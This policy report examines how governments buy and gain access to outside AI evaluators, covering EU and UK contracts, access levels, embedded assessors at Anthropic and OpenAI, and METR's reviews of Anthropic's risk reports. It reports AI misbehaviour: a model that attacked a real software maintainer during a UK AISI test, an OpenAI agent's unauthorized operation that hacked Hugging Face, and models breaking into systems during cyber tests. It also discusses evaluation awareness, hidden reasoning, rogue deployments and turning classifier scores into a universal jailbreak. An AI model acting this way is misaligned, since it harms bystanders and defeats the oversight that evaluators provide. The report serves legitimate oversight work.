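These announcements omit the leaders of the lots on loss of control and manipulation, the winner of the sixth lot, and the price of each contract. The Commission valued the whole tender at €9.08 million in its advance notice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It raised the estimate to €9.33 million in the call for bids, as shown in licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a copy of the call on a Romanian tender site. That averages less than €1.6 million per lot, and at least two of the lots run for about three years. The whole tender is worth less than a fifth of what UK AISI receives in a year.

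Bids closed on August 25, 2025. Technopolis Group held its first meeting with the Commission in January and will work until the end of 2028. The company had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, so it knows the rules well but may be slow to notice a risk that the code overlooks.

Capgemini (2026) announced its selection on November 5, 2026, more than 14 months after bids closed, although the work may have begun earlier. Its consortium will examine whether models can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, or run large-scale attacks (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). By November the AI Office had been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models for three months. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler,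 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The contractors' work could have helped officials decide what to ask, but this is a guess.

Even five months is a long time to wait for a contractor, since open-weight models can catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in about that time. The tender makes more sense as preparation for later emergencies, because the AI Office can now use the contracts to request an urgent assessment without holding another competition.

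### From a question about weapons to a decision

One of the AI Office's contracts is for testing whether a model lowers the technical barriers to making or misusing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) sets out a three-year program for this work.

In the workshops, contractors help decide how much danger is too much, so it is hard to leave policy decisions entirely to the government. For example, a scenario might involve a chemistry graduate who can make a small amount of a toxic compound but cannot increase production. The threshold might be the point at which a model solves that problem more reliably than an ordinary textbook.

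SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats, supplies existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and writes new ones to fill gaps. It also has human experts take tests for comparison, according to SecureBio (2026). Without this comparison, a model's score means little. A model that answers 60% correctly is much more worrying if specialists average 40% than if they average 90%.

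The new tests are private, so outside scientists cannot check the questions for mistakes. The Commission therefore depends on the consortium's own quality control unless it pays someone else to check them.

FAR.AI and its partners will also red team models. For example, the chemist with the factory checklist might work for them and find that a new model gives dangerous advice when a request is written that way. Under the standard procedure, the chemist should record the model version, the number of attempts and the quality of the advice. The finding would then go to the AI Office on the reporting template.

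Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. A high score does not trigger any of these requests automatically, so the AI Office has to decide what to do. Officials might want to repeat the test, ask the developer for its own results, or find out whether other models give the same advice.

The public documents describe this plan but omit the thresholds, the models tested and the scores, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether a finding has changed a decision. The Commission could safely publish how many models the consortium has tested and how many crossed a threshold, even if the questions and answers stay secret. These counts would help the public judge whether the contract was worth the money.

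### Britain's contracts

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes notices of the contracts it awards. These notices show that the institute bought outside help even while it was building up its own staff.

| Start or award | Work | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Automated tests of chemical and biological abilities | Deloitte | £400,000 |
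| October 2024 | Administration of a fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | £2.3 million |
| July 2025 | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous abilities | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million |

Deloitte's task was to cover the full range of relevant chemical and biological abilities, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Four suppliers bid, and price is the only award criterion in the notice. If the institute really chose on price alone, it took a risk, because a cheap set of questions can miss the knowledge that matters most. A year later, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, won a contract for which quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for it, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organizations. The institute had more suppliers to choose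 from this time, but the two contracts differed in work and value, so this doesn't prove that the market had grown.

DSIT bought all three through a list of approved suppliers, so it did not have to advertise each job publicly. Buying this way can be very fast. Bids for the evaluation fund closed on October 9, 2024, and Smarter Society started work on October 21. DSIT (2025) did not publish the notice until October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended.

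The fund was meant to "massively increase" the number of tests the institute could run. Smarter Society only administered it, so most of the expertise must have come from the people who wrote the tests. The notice does not name them or show how much of the £2.3 million they received.

The institute has also bought biology tests from abroad. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a £235,084 contract for evaluations in which models could use tools, with the work to be done in the United States. Another notice is for a review of the institute's own risk assessment methods, for about £64,000. It was sensible to use an outsider for this review, because staff who have spent years developing a method are poorly placed to notice its flaws.

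The notices contain less information about safeguard testing. DSIT describes research on refusals and jailbreaks as the institute's own work, and the institute has collected more attacks through competitions such as Gray Swan's. Its grants have a wider purpose. The money for METR supports research on AI agents. A program announced in May 2024 aimed to make society more resilient to AI risks, since the danger depends on where people use a model as well as on the model itself.

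UK AISI also set out to create more suppliers. According to *AI Strategic Business Partner*, its notice seeking a firm to help it work with the AI market, the institute wanted to stimulate safety research by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend the same approach. They suggest governments could also accredit evaluators, give them computing power, negotiate access to models for them, and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. They think this support makes sense for two to four years, after which governments could focus on supervising a market that pays for itself.

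### American partners

CAISI's partnership with Scale AI on the chemistry test DualChem fits the joint approach in Thurnherr and colleagues' scheme. Before it joined the EU consortium, SecureBio also won an award from CAISI to develop biological evaluations. Its announcement doesn't give the value of the CAISI award or any results.

CAISI has less need than the EU AI Office to hire people who understand weapons, because it can call on specialists elsewhere in the US government. Its budget is also small, and paying for a contract as large as Rethink Priorities' in a single year would use up more than half of it. This makes unpaid cooperation attractive, including through the NIST consortium. But an organization that joins a consortium for free can decide how much work to do, unlike a contractor, which has to deliver what it promised.

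### Dependence on a few suppliers

The same few organizations appear in several of these arrangements. SecureBio develops biological tests for both the EU and the United States, and METR has ties to the EU, Britain and the United States. FAR.AI has roles in two of the EU's lots and also tests models for developers.

If the EU and the US share suppliers and use similar tests, they can compare results more easily and don't both have to pay for the same basic research. But a supplier's mistake could then mislead both. If SecureBio misjudged which step in making a weapon was hardest for a novice, both might overlook the same dangerous model, and each might take the other's result as confirmation. Funding a second group to repeat the most important tests would reduce this risk if the two groups worked from different assumptions, but few people have the necessary skills.

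Contractors can also preserve expertise when a government's own safety institute is cut. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that such an institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its funding. If CAISI shrank, American expertise would survive at organizations such as METR, which relies mainly on donations. Evaluators that depend on government contracts would offer less protection, because the same budget cut would hurt them too.

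The loss of skill inside the state is harder to see. Officials who receive finished reports for three years may never learn how to make a test or why one gives misleading results. When the contracts end, the Commission will keep its private tests, but these will become outdated as models improve, and the people who know how to replace them will work elsewhere. Pay makes the problem worse. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU member states were short of money and losing technical experts to technology companies. He meant national authorities, but the AI Office has to compete for the same people.

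The EU does some of the testing itself. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the JRC are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The AI Office was also recruiting in the summer of 2026, though for contract rather than permanent posts (European Commission, 2026). These employees will be most useful if they help write and run the contractors' tests. A useful check would be to see whether they can run a contractor's test on a new model without help and explain the score.

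## How much access do outside evaluators get?

Outsiders need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or look inside a closed one. Developers have given different outsiders very different amounts of access, and have sometimes changed what they allow from one model to the next. Even if a government hires excellent testers, it can learn little if the developer gives them the wrong version of a model or only three days to test it.

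### The parts of access

Many outside tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators can learn more if they also see the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. When a model doesn't explain how to make a poison, the trace may show whether it was able to but refused, or was unable to.

Developers can also supply a helpful-only version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model described earlier gave the chemist dangerous advice when the request looked like a factory checklist. An evaluator can use the public version to confirm that this disguise works, but a helpful-only version lets the evaluator ask plainly and find out how much help an attacker would get if every safeguard failed.

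Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that prompts did not. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. But an evaluator can study the model's inner workings without a copy, using tools that run on the developer's servers.

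Evaluators need information too, such as what the training data contained, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. Without it, they may spend days rediscovering a weakness the company already knows about. They also need enough time to fix a broken test and run it again.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, information and time as separate parts of access because more of one does not fully make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from inputs and outputs alone, even for someone who has all the training data.

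The parts of an evaluator's access affect one another. An evaluator with five days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. If a release date forces the test to be short, access to log-probabilities helps. These show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, so the evaluator can estimate the chance of a dangerous answer from fewer attempts, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times.

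Charnock and colleagues do not count the right to publish as part of access. For a government that did not commission the test, this right may matter more than the parts they list, because officials may never hear of a finding the evaluator has to keep secret.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which they match to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

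| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs and outputs, reasoning traces, versions from earlier in training, versions without refusals or filters | Topics left out of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | How the company ran its tests, settings of the finished product | At least 20 working days |
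| AL3, white-box | Full view of the model's internal activity, training toward goals the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on which employees can use the model | More than 20 working days |

An AL1 evaluator can find out before release whether the model is capable of giving the chemist's dangerous advice. Someone with only the public version has to wait for the release, and if the model then refuses, they may not be able to tell whether it could have given the advice.

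At AL2, the evaluator can test whether someone could train the model to give the advice by showing it examples. This matters most when the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. An AL1 evaluator can only try more prompts, and failing to get the advice that way would not show that the model couldn't be trained to give it.

At AL1, a reasoning trace may reveal that the model recognized the test and held back, but only if the model writes down its suspicion. An AL3 evaluator can also look for signs that don't appear in the text by examining the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing a request. These methods have worked mainly on open models, so they provide evidence but not a definite answer.

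Developers have often given outside evaluators less access than even AL1 calls for. AL1 requires at least 20 working days, but Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no sign in public documents that any developer had allowed more than 20 working days or let outside evaluators try white-box methods on a closed model, though some private arrangements may have been more generous. They think developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks.

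### Apollo's case for deeper access

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to models' inner workings. Much of its case rests on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone, but Apollo warned that the model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests. More prompts of the same kind could not have settled whether that was the reason.

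Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and in that time the model could run unauthorized copies of itself or sabotage the training of its successor. According to Apollo, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders usually test.

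The danger also depends on how the company oversees the model. Even with the weights, an evaluator could not tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, or whether anyone acts on an alarm. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers with access equivalent to an employee's.

This argument served Apollo's interests, since Apollo was preparing to do such work and announced a contract for it with OpenAI seven weeks later. Developers could also point to independent tests of early versions of models, which OpenAI has supported since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But those tests would not have shown how OpenAI's own staff were using and monitoring its agents.

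### What governments get

Safety institutes have had better access than most private evaluators, at least to safeguards. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguard classifiers. They also shared design details, known weaknesses, content policies and the scores the classifiers assigned to particular messages. Charnock and colleagues use this as an example of AL2.

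The scores are especially useful because they show a tester whether a new wording came closer to getting past the filter, so the tester can improve the attack step by step. A criminal would see only that the filter blocked the request. Seeing the scores probably helped the British and American teams build the automated system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one.

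CAISI's May 2026 agreements extended its voluntary testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues classify as AL1 access. But because CAISI runs classified tests, it may still learn more than a private evaluator with deeper access about whether a model's advice would help a real weapons program.

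In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 provided for classified benchmarking of models and voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed only three would fall within the order's limit. AL1 instead sets a minimum of 20 working days, which is slightly less than 30 calendar days.

Governments also compete for testing time before release. In September 2026, the US government asked developers to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did, according to City AM, a London business newspaper. Testing second would leave UK AISI with fewer days if the release date stayed the same, and it had less than a week with some models even before the request. American agencies could compensate by sharing their results, but British officials may not be able to see or use results from classified tests. The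 request also puts UK AISI behind an American counterpart that has less money and fewer testing staff.

In the same month, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. Anthropic may have been responding to the American request, but it was under no obligation to let the institute test the model. Although UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years, a single decision by the company left it without early access to one of the most capable models in the world.

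### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators began to get much deeper access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

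In September, after the Hugging Face incident alarmed the field, the leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, staff or any influence over decisions.

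Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. Its stated reason is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study that information and give the public their conclusions.

METR's six-person team has Anthropic's equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

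OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, whom it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but OpenAI assigned each assessor a particular subject and gave it access suited to that subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements from the evaluators' perspective.

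| Evaluator and company | Access | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes, with no veto |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR | Varies by evaluator | Varies by evaluator | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring systems, and approved employees; six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavorable | Two reports |
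| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can remove confidential information | METR publishes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected internal tests; six weeks | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
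| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can use internal tools at Anthropic much as an employee would, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, within which it can set its own priorities. Officials comparing METR's reports on the two companies should therefore not treat a problem's absence from the OpenAI report as evidence that OpenAI does not have it.

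Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire has the clearest mandate to look inside the models, which comes close to the white-box work that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. But its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares its role to contract work for OpenAI. The public may therefore learn the least from the assessor with the deepest technical access.

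Transluce's staff will use at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. A complete report that includes these results will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's announced terms do not include sending this report to any government, so officials would have to get it from OpenAI.

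Apollo faces an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell its staff. It can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. The rule guards against rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

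Transluce has similar protection. It can report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A safety institute would still lack the missing information, but it would at least know what to ask OpenAI for.

AI safety researchers criticized OpenAI's terms within days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might find staff discussing problems missing from formal reports. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from raising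 concerns privately.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce itself rejects the term for its pilot. But six weeks or four months is much longer than the week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

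In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before a report is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay protects the public if attackers could exploit the problem, but, as with bounty reports, it need not apply to a confidential report to a safety institute.

### The case for limits

Developers have reasons to limit access even when they have nothing to hide. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of these reasons. It was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, and draws on input from 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

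RUSI's matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to dangers such as theft of the model, tampering, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind, because a malicious evaluator could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least risk overall. But every kind of access carries some risk. Someone who can only query the model, for example, can still collect thousands of answers and use them to train a copy.

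Meta's LLaMA is an example of access going wrong. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take it back. A leak of a current frontier model would be far more serious.

The matrix is less useful for judging how likely such harm is. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples do not involve evaluators. Their example for the theft of know-how is a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. Developers already trust many employees with sensitive material, so six vetted evaluators using company equipment probably add little to the risk of theft.

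Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to query a model as a high risk for jailbreaks, but once a model is on sale, every customer has that ability. They put fine-tuning in their most dangerous category, changing a model's internals, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2 and think developers can offer it safely. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers cannot plant a backdoor in the version that customers use. The copy may still be dangerous because it lacks safeguards, but the developer can delete it after the test.

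Evaluators can themselves be targets for hackers. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use a model, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only on public models, which anyone could pay to use. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more valuable. Organizations that test models for several developers are also attractive targets, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

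Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries have solved similar problems. Companies in those industries let auditors read sensitive documents in secure rooms, give them accounts that expire automatically, and record what they open. Evaluators can examine a model through tools that never release its weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend many of the same controls, to enable outside testing rather than prevent it. Embedded evaluators, who work on a developer's premises and equipment, also do not have to keep its secrets on their own systems, which removes one weakness. But developers need staff to run these controls, and a company rushing toward a release may not want to spare them.

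Tests can also harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

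A well-funded state institute with legitimate access came close to harming a member of the public, and neither theft nor carelessness with passwords caused it. RUSI's matrix would not have helped anyone foresee this, because Hurel and colleagues considered people who misuse or mishandle access but set aside models that misbehave on their own. They also left out government regulators as evaluators.

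The incident strongly supports containing tests but gives little reason to keep outsiders away from models. Anthropic's own models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, so testing only inside the company would not have removed the danger. UK AISI could prevent a repeat by cutting off the internet and using imitation websites, but a model may notice that the websites are fake and behave better than it would in real use. As a compromise, UK AISI could let the model read the real internet but have a person approve anything it tries to send. That would make long tests slower and more expensive, and evaluators would need more than a week to run them.

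## What have evaluators admitted by the companies found, and who saw it?

METR has produced the best public record of what happens after a developer gives outsiders access. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR saw evidence that Anthropic left out of the public versions of those reports, so its reviews show what outsiders learned and how much of it the public could read.

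### A correction in the pilot report

In its first report, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic relied heavily on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

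METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out after ten weeks of questions and revisions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions, several of which concerned the reasoning trace. If training penalizes a model for writing about deception in its trace, the model may learn to omit such thoughts and still act on them, which would falsely reassure anyone reading the trace. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the trace. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

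A follow-up question was enough to produce this correction. Nobody could have got this information by prompting the public model, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what the company's employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring at best.

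Anthropic had also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR found them small and thought Anthropic's reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, justified them. The only redacted material that affected METR's assessment concerned how much Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public report that it had shared some of this evidence with METR.

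METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning trace. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues. Readers of the final version could not see every issue METR had first found.

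### Weak evidence for a plausible conclusion

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this claim and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. In May 2026, METR published both its original review and an updated one.

Anthropic had surveyed people who used the model internally. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse questions and a poor framing, and had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced the researchers.

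METR had more information than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had shared a private supplement that included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions. METR still thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, and on the original evidence alone METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A regulator waiting for METR's opinion before allowing the release would have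 waited about three months.

### Four companies in one report

The Frontier Risk Report, also from May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The warning soon looked reasonable, because in late June OpenAI's agents began the unauthorized operation that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, although this happened during a test rather than in the company's ordinary work.

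METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. It also openly describes what METR conceded to get the companies to take part. Any company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as it left before approving the use of its non-public information. Four companies finished, and readers can't tell whether others started and left.

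METR let the companies redact or anonymize non-public information. It disclosed these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to the reader. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that the need to stay on good terms with the companies had influenced these choices.

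Officials could therefore learn that the problem existed across the industry, but not which company had the weakest controls. An agency with only a few inspectors would want to know that. The companies did give up the right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed it in two parts. METR published the first part, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, on October 20. It published the second, on automated research and development, on November 5, along with an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own work. If AI models help a company build better models, the company may progress too fast for outsiders, or its own safety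 staff, to keep up.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

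METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
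| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its old speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and mean that the true acceleration is probably well below two. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

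METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would therefore be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

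That calculation is rough, but METR's central figures are compatible with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

The private version of Anthropic's report was more revealing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

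An official reading the public sentence could reasonably have thought the speedup was 1.3. Anthropic's statement was accurate by the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. The public learned this because an outsider had read both versions and was free to compare them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, ties commitments to a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal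 capacity, and did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk in 2025 and in May 2026. An official who noted only that METR agreed would have missed its May complaint about weak evidence and its November warning about the threshold.

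### What a government can conclude from the public version

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

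A government can conclude that METR believes Anthropic has accelerated, probably to about twice its earlier pace, and that Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that belief. It can also see the index results and how much they depend on the method of analysis. This is more than most officials had before. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

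But a government cannot use the public version to check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusion. This is a bigger problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another team might have looked at the same material and settled on 1.5.

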